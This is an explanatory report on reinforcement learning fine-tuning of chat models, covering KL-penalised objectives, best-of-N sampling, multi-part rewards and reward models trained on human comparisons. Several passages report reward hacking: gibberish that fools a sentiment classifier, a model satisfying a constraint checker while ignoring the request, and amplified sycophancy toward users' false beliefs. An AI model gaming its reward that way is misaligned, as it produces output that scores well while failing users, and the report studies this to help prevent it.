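# Reinforcement learning fine-tuning of dialogue models: objectives, reward models and effects on response quality

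## What reinforcement learning adds to a trained chat model

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of dialogue models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model writes responses to a large set of prompts, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to specify in advance but fairly easy to judge afterwards, such as whether an answer is helpful or its tone suits the occasion. They also use it where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code.

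Two other stages come first, and both work by imitation.

### Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. It learns grammar, many facts and how to continue almost any document, but not how to act as an assistant. Given a question, it may answer it or write five more questions, because text on the web does both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) says that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that making a model larger does not by itself make it better at following them.

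Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows it. Developers collect prompts together with good responses and train the model to reproduce them. The prompt is everything the model has in front of it when it starts to write, including earlier turns of the conversation, and the response is the reply that follows. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the response y, the model assigns the whole response a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

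π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

SFT adjusts the weights to increase log π(y | x) for every example in the collection. In reinforcement learning, the distribution π is called the policy, the rule by which the model picks its next action. The text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this view to compare training methods.

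### Where imitation falls short

After SFT, a model already answers questions in the expected form, and often does so well. But SFT raises the probability of example responses, which is only loosely related to producing good ones. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the SFT objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a choice between synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate every demonstration, including careless ones.

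Someone who could not draft a tactful letter of complaint can often tell which of two drafts is better. Training on comparisons makes use of that judgement, so the model is not limited to what the writers of demonstrations managed to produce. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on human choices between summaries, and labelers preferred its output to the summary by the post's own writer 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained with SFT alone, was preferred 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from the longer summaries written by models trained on comparisons, but after a correction for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter version was still preferred about 65% of the time.

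In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using the same set of human comparisons: fitting the policy to them directly, or first training a reward model (a model that scores responses as a stand-in for human judgement) and then running reinforcement learning against it. The reward model cannot add information, and they proved that both methods produce the same policy under idealised conditions, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions. In practice, using a reward model usually works better. They tested several explanations on a summarisation task and favour the one they found the least evidence against, which is that for many problems a model that judges responses well is simpler than one that writes them well. If so, the data are enough to learn the reward model, and reinforcement learning only has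 to search among the policies that score well under it.

Another criticism of imitation is that it doesn't teach the model to recover from its own mistakes. During SFT, the model predicts each token of a demonstration from the correct preceding text, but in use it continues from its own text. Researchers call the resulting problem exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes how small errors accumulate over a long response and lead the model into text unlike its training data, where it has no examples of recovery to draw on. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about very long inputs and outputs, where errors have more room to compound. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own text, so the model encounters these situations during training.

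Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains much. A language model can only append tokens, so seeing its mistakes teaches it to recover from them only if it has some way to backtrack. The objection seems right, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. A model that gets a low score for an error becomes less likely to repeat it, whether or not it ever learns to repair one.

### One training step

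Suppose a user's boiler has failed for the third time this winter, and they ask for a message to the landlord in under 100 words. The current policy samples four responses. Each is a rollout, a response (or a whole conversation) that the policy generates during training for scoring.

One response is a short, firm message that asks for a repair date. Another makes the same request after two sentences of sympathy for the user. A third offers general advice on writing to landlords but no message, and the last threatens action under a housing law that does not exist. If the scorer gives them rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, which serves as the expected score. A response's advantage is its score minus the expected score. The firm message has an advantage of 0.4, so the algorithm makes it more likely. The sympathetic one has an advantage of zero, so its probability stays roughly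 the same. The general advice and the invented law have advantages of -0.1 and -0.3, so they become less likely. PPO and GRPO, two widely used update algorithms, differ chiefly in how they estimate the expected score.

The reward is a single number for the whole response, which is usual in this kind of training according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It doesn't show which words produced it, so training pushes up the probability of every token in the firm message, including those that contributed nothing. Useful patterns separate from accidental ones only over many prompts and samples, so each step changes the weights very little. Most developers also penalise the policy for moving far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

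SFT and reinforcement learning both change log π(y | x). SFT only raises it, for text that someone else supplied, while reinforcement learning raises or lowers it for text the model has just written. Zhao and colleagues call the first kind of learning off-policy and the second on-policy. External examples can show a model behaviour that it would hardly ever produce unaided. Reinforcement learning can reward such behaviour only once it appears in a sample, which is a good reason to run SFT first.

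Reinforcement learning also needs the samples to differ. If all four messages to the landlord had earned the same score, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the step. Sagtani and Garg (2026) report a similar case in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. On a task with exactly checkable answers, SFT on 1,200 demonstrations raised the score on the hard part of the benchmark from about 0.31 to 0.785. Sixty further steps of reinforcement learning added 0.22 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.33 points on problems of a somewhat different kind. The errors that remained after SFT were mostly identical across samples, so there was little to compare. Sixty steps is a short run, and no set of 1,200 demonstrations comes close to covering open-ended conversation, but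 the result is a good reason to avoid crediting reinforcement learning with gains that SFT had already made.

### Where the reward comes from

Developers build the scorer in one of three ways, and they could use any of them for the landlord's message.

People might compare the four drafts and pick the one they would rather send. Since nobody can read every rollout of a large training run, developers collect a limited number of these choices, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to score the rollouts. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second language model can judge the drafts instead, often using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The rubric might require that the message ask for a repair date, invent no laws and stay civil. When AI judgements supply the reward, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).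 *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early case, still used human comparisons for helpfulness but used a model's judgements for harm.

The remaining option is a verifiable reward, which involves no judgement of taste. A program can count the words and confirm that there are fewer than 100, just as it can run code against tests or compare a sum with the known answer. This reward is consistent and easy to compute, but it measures only what the program checks, so a rude message of 99 words passes.

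Current pipelines mix these sources because a single assistant has to do all of these things. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek finished training its reasoning model R1 with a round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. The categories also overlap, since an AI judge that developers have tuned until it agrees with human raters is indirectly a source of human preference.

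### History: from hand-written rewards to InstructGPT

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train chatbots before the assistants that made it famous existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) tried to stop chatbots trained only by imitation from replying "I don't know" to nearly anything. That reply was common in the training data and fitted almost every context. They had two simulated speakers talk to each other for up to five turns and wrote the reward by hand. A quarter of it measured how easy a turn was to answer (in effect, how unlikely it was to provoke one of eight dull replies), a quarter penalised repetition, and half measured coherence with the preceding turns. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) based the reward on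 people's behaviour instead. They recorded conversations between people and more than 40 dialogue models, and rewarded signs of a good conversation such as positive sentiment, length and the number of words the person typed. They also penalised divergence from the pre-trained model.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined that penalty with a large pre-trained model, OpenAI's GPT-2, and a reward model trained on people's explicit choices. For simple matters of style, a model trained with 5,000 choices of the best of four continuations produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less smoothly. With 60,000 labels, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers liked this, perhaps because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. In the 2020 summarisation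 work, Stiennon and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into giving labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, until labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

Two projects in 2022 applied the method to general assistants. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps: SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, a reward model trained on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. They called the result InstructGPT, and the recipe became standard around the time ChatGPT appeared. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, skipped the demonstrations. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose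 between two responses at every turn, and the team retrained its models on the new choices about once a week. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant to hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advised caution about this figure because it may not hold for real-world tasks.

### What has changed since 2022

Training still uses the same stages, but the balance between them has changed. By Lambert's account, the early recipe used around 10,000 SFT examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly generated by other models, and ended with a small round of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. For DeepSeek R1, that last round became the main stage of training and continued until scores stopped improving. In 2026 several developers switched to training separate specialist models, each with its own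 reinforcement learning, and merging them by distillation. In this step, a single student model writes responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. Kimi K3 has nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 has more than ten. Lambert notes that laboratories are far from unanimous about this approach.

Beam is an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that the company Reflection introduced in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained two copies of the model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, one for conversation and values and the other for agentic work such as coding and web search, then combined them through distillation. The rewards for the conversational copy came from automatic checks, an AI judge applying rubrics, and reward models calibrated against human ratings.

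## The objective: more reward while staying close to the starting model

The training step in the landlord example raised the probability of drafts that scored well, and most developers add a penalty for moving far from the reference model. Put together, these give the standard objective. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

In the first term, x is a training prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy, r(x, y) is its reward, and E is the average over many prompts and responses. The second term contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the reference model, π_ref:

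KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

This average also runs over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy writes text that is unlikely under the reference model. The unit is the nat. A response that is e (about 2.72) times as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes one nat.

The number β sets the penalty for diverging from the starting model. At β = 0.1, each nat of divergence cancels out a tenth of a point of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Lambert describes much of the research on RLHF as a study of how to use a "KL budget".

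### What goes wrong without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue excerpts from novels, with the reward coming from a classifier trained to recognise positive sentiment in Amazon reviews. Without the penalty, the model continued quite different excerpts with the same string: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for varied output made the text more varied, but it was still gibberish.

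The classifier had learned from real reviews, so its scores were meaningless on text unlike any review. Reward models have the same weakness because developers train them on the responses of particular models. The KL penalty keeps the policy's output close to that kind of text. In these experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, since labelers judged only style.

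Keeping the model close to its starting point can't repair a bad reward. In one overnight run, a bug reversed the reward, but training still pushed the model towards natural language. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. Human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. These values don't carry over to other projects because they depend on the scale of the reward. Even within one project, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence, such as 6 nats for vivid description or 10 for positive sentiment, and adjusted β automatically, by at most 2% at a time, to reach it. *Dynamic Multi-Reward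 Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes a cruder safeguard, discarding any run that ends above 20 nats, because such runs tended to show repetitive reward hacking (raising the score by exploiting its flaws).

### The ideal solution

The objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. Take a single prompt, leave x out of the notation, and write the objective as a sum over all possible responses:

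J = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward fits inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all responses. Call its actual sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives

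J = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so training can only affect the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is π*. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The argument isn't specific to language, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) derives the same formula for diffusion models using Lagrange multipliers instead.

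Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing these by their total, 2.79, gives the new probabilities. At β = 0.5 the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

| | Reward | Reference model | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.5 |
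|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

As training goes on, each point of reward requires more divergence from the starting model. The first 0.65 points required 0.32 nats, and the next 0.41 added another 0.59. Response B scores better than A but still loses a little of its probability at β = 1 and almost half at β = 0.5, because probability shifts to C.

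Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same amount to every reward changes only Z. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

Some papers use β the other way round, so that a larger β gives the reward more weight. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the KL term by 1/β, so its solution contains exp(β · reward), and its β = 2 corresponds to β = 0.5 in this report.

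### Reweighting what the model could already say

The ideal policy redistributes probability among the responses the reference model could already produce, so a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, but that the probability of a whole response can be extremely small.

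Reweighting can change the model's probabilities drastically. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one response against another by e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹. In practice, sampling is the tighter limit, since a one-in-a-billion response is unlikely to appear in the 256,000 rollouts of InstructGPT's training. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal policy's reward in their sentiment task and found that their trained policy still fell well short of it after two million rollouts, though longer training closed most of the gap.

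A policy can also improve in stages. Once a slightly better kind of answer becomes common, variations on it become common enough to sample, and some of those may score better still. The result therefore does not imply that a reasonable number of samples from the starting model would have included the trained model's typical answers. Developers can also use SFT to introduce a behaviour before they reward it. Beam rarely produced responses admitting that it did not know an answer, so Reflection first fine-tuned it on examples, about two thirds of which declined to answer, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it when to decline.

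### Best-of-N sampling

A developer can also optimize for a reward without changing any weights. In best-of-N sampling, the reference model writes N responses to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Raising N strengthens the optimization toward high reward, much as lowering β does.

With the three responses above, A is selected only if all N samples are A, which has probability 0.5ᴺ. C is selected if it appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.8ᴺ. For N = 4, the probabilities of selecting A, B and C are 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59. For N = 8, they are 0.004, 0.16 and 0.83, close to those of the ideal policy at β = 0.5.

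Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N also reweights the reference model, and does so exactly, whereas reinforcement learning only approximates its ideal reweighting. Let U be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score no higher than a given response. If ties are negligible, best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by N · Uᴺ⁻¹. At N = 8, a top-scoring response becomes eight times as likely, and a response with the median score becomes one-sixteenth as likely.

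The formula depends only on the ranking of the rewards, not their size. If the reward model mistakenly gave C a score of 20 instead of 2, best-of-8 would still pick C 83% of the time, but the ideal policy at β = 1 would produce C almost every time. Best-of-N is therefore less affected by a single wildly wrong score. It also can't move as far from the starting model, because no response can become more than N times as likely, which limits the divergence to log N. Reaching the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for positive sentiment would take at least 22,000 samples per prompt.

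Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute once, during training, while best-of-N multiplies the compute needed for every answer. Developers can avoid this repeated computation by using best-of-N to make training data, as Reflection did for tasks with long documents. It sampled several answers from an open-weight model, selected the best, and kept it for supervised fine-tuning if it passed a threshold. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N both reproduce the reward's mistakes because they amplify whatever is overrepresented among high-scoring responses, which can include agreement with a user's false beliefs. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to the loss of quality as optimization against the reward increases.

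### The penalty token by token

The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the penalty splits into one piece per token:

β · [ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the training program subtracts this amount from the reward at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the penalty at β = 0.02 is about 0.014. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the penalty is negative and slightly increases the reward, but the average penalty over the policy's own samples is never negative.

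The penalty's effect depends on how it is implemented. If a programmer puts the log-ratio directly into the loss and differentiates it, instead of subtracting it from the reward, the resulting gradient averages exactly zero on fresh samples. The penalty then does nothing to keep the model close to the starting model, even though the logged estimate of the divergence is correct. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that models trained with unbiased gradients performed better, both on tasks like those in training and on others.

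### Recipes that weaken or drop it

Several recent recipes for reasoning models leave out the penalty, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 that report better performance without it. The argument is that learning to reason at length takes a model far from where it started, so the penalty limits a change that developers want. One of the original reasons for the penalty is also weaker when a program scores the final answer by comparing it with the known one. Unlike a reward model, the program doesn't become unreliable when the surrounding text looks unfamiliar.

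According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), this argument applies mostly to base models, which have had no SFT. The paper found that the penalty still helped to keep training stable and outputs varied for a model that already wrote coherent reasoning. To loosen the restriction, it occasionally replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty limits movement from that copy instead of the original model. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) also argues that a fixed reference model holds back progress, but that removing the penalty is often unwise because the policy chooses among an enormous number of possible texts and receives little reward to guide it. Most of this debate concerns problems with checkable answers. The case for some restraint is stronger in open-ended conversation, where the reward usually comes from a learned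 model.

Without the penalty, the main remaining limit is on the size of each update. PPO compares the new probability of each sampled token with its probability under the policy that generated it (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*). Once the ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. InstructGPT's limit was 20%. This restrains individual updates, but their combined effect can still be large. Forty successive increases of 20% make a token almost 1,500 times as likely. The total change then depends on the learning rate, the length of the run and how much reward is left to gain. Reflection kept its conversational runs short and had people evaluate the model regularly, which let it adjust training when the reward encouraged undesirable behaviour.

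Reports on such runs sometimes give a KL figure that doesn't measure distance from the starting model. For Beam's agentic copy, Reflection reports a median of 0.00022 nats per token between the policy in training and the slightly older versions that generated the rollouts. This figure measures how closely rollout generation kept up with training.

### InstructGPT's pre-training term

Staying close to the reference model on the training prompts does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their model worse at several standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this an "alignment tax", and added a third term to the objective to reduce it:

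γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here z is a passage of text from GPT-3's pre-training data. The term is the ordinary pre-training objective, so the model keeps training on next-token prediction while it learns from rewards. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight pre-training examples for every rollout.

On DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, the largest GPT-3 model scored 35.3 when given a few worked examples. Reinforcement learning reduced the score to 27.8 without the extra term and to 33.3 with it. On SQuADv2, another reading test, the corresponding scores were 69.8, 52.0 and 69.9. Adding the term had little effect on how much labelers preferred the model's responses, which is what the training was meant to improve.

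Ouyang and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler remedy of raising β on their smallest model. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the benchmark scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, while the pre-training term covers all sorts of text.

### Combining several rewards

So far r(x, y) has been one number, but developers want responses to be helpful, accurate, safe and reasonably short, and they often score each quality separately. The rule that combines these scores determines which response gets the higher reward when the scores conflict.

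A forceful draft of the message to the landlord that cites an invented law might score 0.9 for persuasiveness and 0.2 for accuracy, while a plain draft might score 0.6 and 1.0.

| Rule | Forceful draft | Plain draft |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 80% persuasiveness, 20% accuracy | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Persuasiveness × accuracy | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Persuasiveness, but zero if accuracy is below 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |

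In a weighted sum, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another, and changing the weights is enough to make the model favour invented laws. In the ideal solution, each component contributes a factor of exp(weight × score / β), so it effectively has its own β. But a component on which all the samples score about the same has little influence, however heavily the developer weights it, because only differences in reward matter.

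Reflection used several of these rules for Beam. It subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer, because its reward model favoured long responses. Training on tasks in which the model had to question a simulated user also led it to ask needless follow-up questions in ordinary conversation. To correct this, Reflection added two graders, one for unnecessary content and one for withheld content, such as a question in place of an answer. It multiplied the preference score by their penalties, and based the weight of each on how often the grader's flags matched human labels. Multiplication removes a fraction of the score, so an otherwise excellent response loses more points and can't easily make up for the penalty with its other qualities.

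For instructions with exact constraints, Reflection rewarded a response only if a program confirmed that it met the constraint and a judge confirmed that it addressed the request. When only the program checked responses, the model learned to satisfy the constraint without addressing the request. Another set of tasks had about 22 criteria per prompt, and a response scored 1 if it met every required criterion and 0 otherwise. This produced more responses that succeeded on all of them than averaging the criteria did. The drawback is that rewards are sparse. A model that meets each of 22 criteria 90% of the time, independently, meets all of them in only about 10% of its responses.

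Relative values also matter within a single reward. For factual questions, Reflection gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right receives an average reward of p for answering, so answering is better than declining only when p is above 0.5. If the reward for declining had been 0.2, the model would have been encouraged to guess whenever p was above 0.2. The mixture of prompts also weights the rewards, because it determines how often each one applies. These factual questions made up about 3% of the mixture.

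## Building a reward model from human comparisons

The objective takes the reward r(x, y) as given. In RLHF, a reward model trained on people's choices supplies it.

### Collecting the comparisons

Most of the judges are paid contractors. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants for their ability to spot harmful outputs and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, then gave the labelers detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. The instructions influence what the reward model learns. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first when judging training responses, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned slightly different priorities from the ones the researchers cared about most.

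Many developers now buy human comparisons from data companies. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and delivering a batch each week for six weeks. Developers usually discard more of the early batches, while both sides are still working out what the instructions mean. Some developers also ask their users to choose between two answers, or collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

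A labeler typically sees a prompt with two responses and picks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Bai and colleagues used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Before training, developers often reduce the rating to which response the labeler preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The preferred response in a pair only has to be better than the other, so both may be wrong.

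Scoring each response separately requires labelers to share a fixed idea of what each score means, such as what makes a message to a landlord a 4 out of 5. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a 2026 survey, notes that people use rating scales inconsistently, tend towards the middle and are influenced by the order of the items. Choosing between two responses avoids much of this, but does not record how strong the preference is. The survey measured how much information this loses on HelpSteer3, a public collection of human judgements from NVIDIA. Plain choices contained most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, and scores and written comments added little. The test somewhat favours choices because its target was itself a preference.

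For Beam, Reflection collected both kinds of judgement. Annotators rated responses on a 5-point scale for nine attributes: safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. They also compared each response with one from another model. Five annotators labelled every pair, and Reflection used the mean of the three who agreed most. This removes careless ratings, but it can also remove the ratings of a sizeable minority. If five people rate a response 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5, the label is 2.3, while the mean of all five is 3.4.

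Reflection gathered new labels every two weeks, on 200 to 300 prompts, with responses from the latest versions of Beam. It ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many ratings, and found a single dominant "quality" factor that had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference. But what counted as quality changed. Coverage had the largest weight for early, weaker versions of Beam, and its weight later fell relative to that of focus. Presumably, once most responses dealt with the whole request, they differed more in how much else they included. A reward model trained only on the early labels would have kept rewarding extra coverage. Reflection used the new labels to recalibrate its generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgement.

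Lambert gives a related reason for collecting fresh data. Each model family has its own writing style, so comparisons between responses from the model being fine-tuned, or a closely related one, train the reward model on the kind of text it will score.

### How often people agree

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from random choices. A separate group that Ouyang and colleagues had not screened agreed on 77.3%.

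More recent figures are no higher. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed on an average of 71.4% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts. In *HREF* (2024), which covers 11 kinds of instruction, agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%.

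People also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and the comparisons concerned how an assistant should use its memory of a user, which is partly a matter of taste. But if the result holds more widely, much of the disagreement between labelers comes from inconsistency rather than different values.

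Combining several labelers' judgments reduces inconsistency. In their 2020 work on summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Three labels cost three times as much as one, so developers have to choose between more consistent labels and labels for more prompts.

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which people agree with one another, although *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* calls the experts' agreement of 71.4% a practical upper bound. Suppose that for every pair, 84% of people would choose the same response. Two people picked at random would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a model that always picks the popular response would match a random person 84% of the time. If people are instead unanimous about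 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, both figures are 73%. The best possible accuracy at 73% agreement can therefore be anywhere from 73% to 84%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time, so they did nearly as well as one labeler predicting another.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that people choose response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

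P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the loss

L = −log P(chosen over rejected)

averaged over all the comparisons.

Suppose the reward model gives the firm message to the landlord a score of 1.2 and the sympathetic one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts that 69% of people will choose the firm message. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeler chooses the firm message, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the labeler chooses the sympathetic one. In both cases, training pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down. The strength of the push is the probability that the model gave to the response the labeler didn't choose, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so pairs that the model already predicts confidently and correctly hardly affect it.

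When labelers disagree about a pair, their choices push the scores in opposite directions. If 69% of them choose the firm message, these effects balance at a score difference of 0.8. The average loss there is 0.62, a little below the 0.69 that a model would get by predicting 50% every time. Further training on this pair can't reduce the loss, because the labelers disagree.

The difference between two scores therefore measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much better that response is. The difference is about 3 if 95% of labelers prefer a response with one spelling mistake corrected, but only 0.4 if 60% recognise that one answer is far more useful than another. During reinforcement learning, the model then gains more reward from correcting the spelling than from giving the more useful answer.

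### Giving a language model a scalar output

A language model's last layer normally converts its internal representation of the text, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. To build a scalar reward model, developers usually copy the SFT model and replace this layer with one that computes a single weighted sum of those numbers. The model reads the prompt and the complete response, and its output at the last token is r(x, y). Training adjusts the copied layers along with the new one, so the reward model can use what it learned about language and facts in pre-training.

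Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved compute and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. They also put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same update. When they shuffled the pairs instead, a response could appear in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Developers have typically stopped after one pass to avoid overfitting. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a second pass can help, and eight of their eighteen best reward models were trained with one.

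Adding 10 to both scores in the landlord example leaves the difference at 0.8, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. The zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average. Labelers only compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons also don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. A poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 1. This doesn't affect the KL-penalised objective, which depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. But a developer who discards every response below a fixed score may also remove certain kinds of prompt along with the bad responses.

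### Where a single score falls short

Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer to some question and 40% prefer a detailed one. A well-fitted reward model scores the short answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference model writes each kind half the time, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a short answer by 1.5¹⁰, about 58, and writes one 98% of the time. The policy almost always gives the answer the majority prefers, even though the reward model represents the split correctly. A prompt that states what the user wants can avoid this problem, provided the reward model's scores reflect it.

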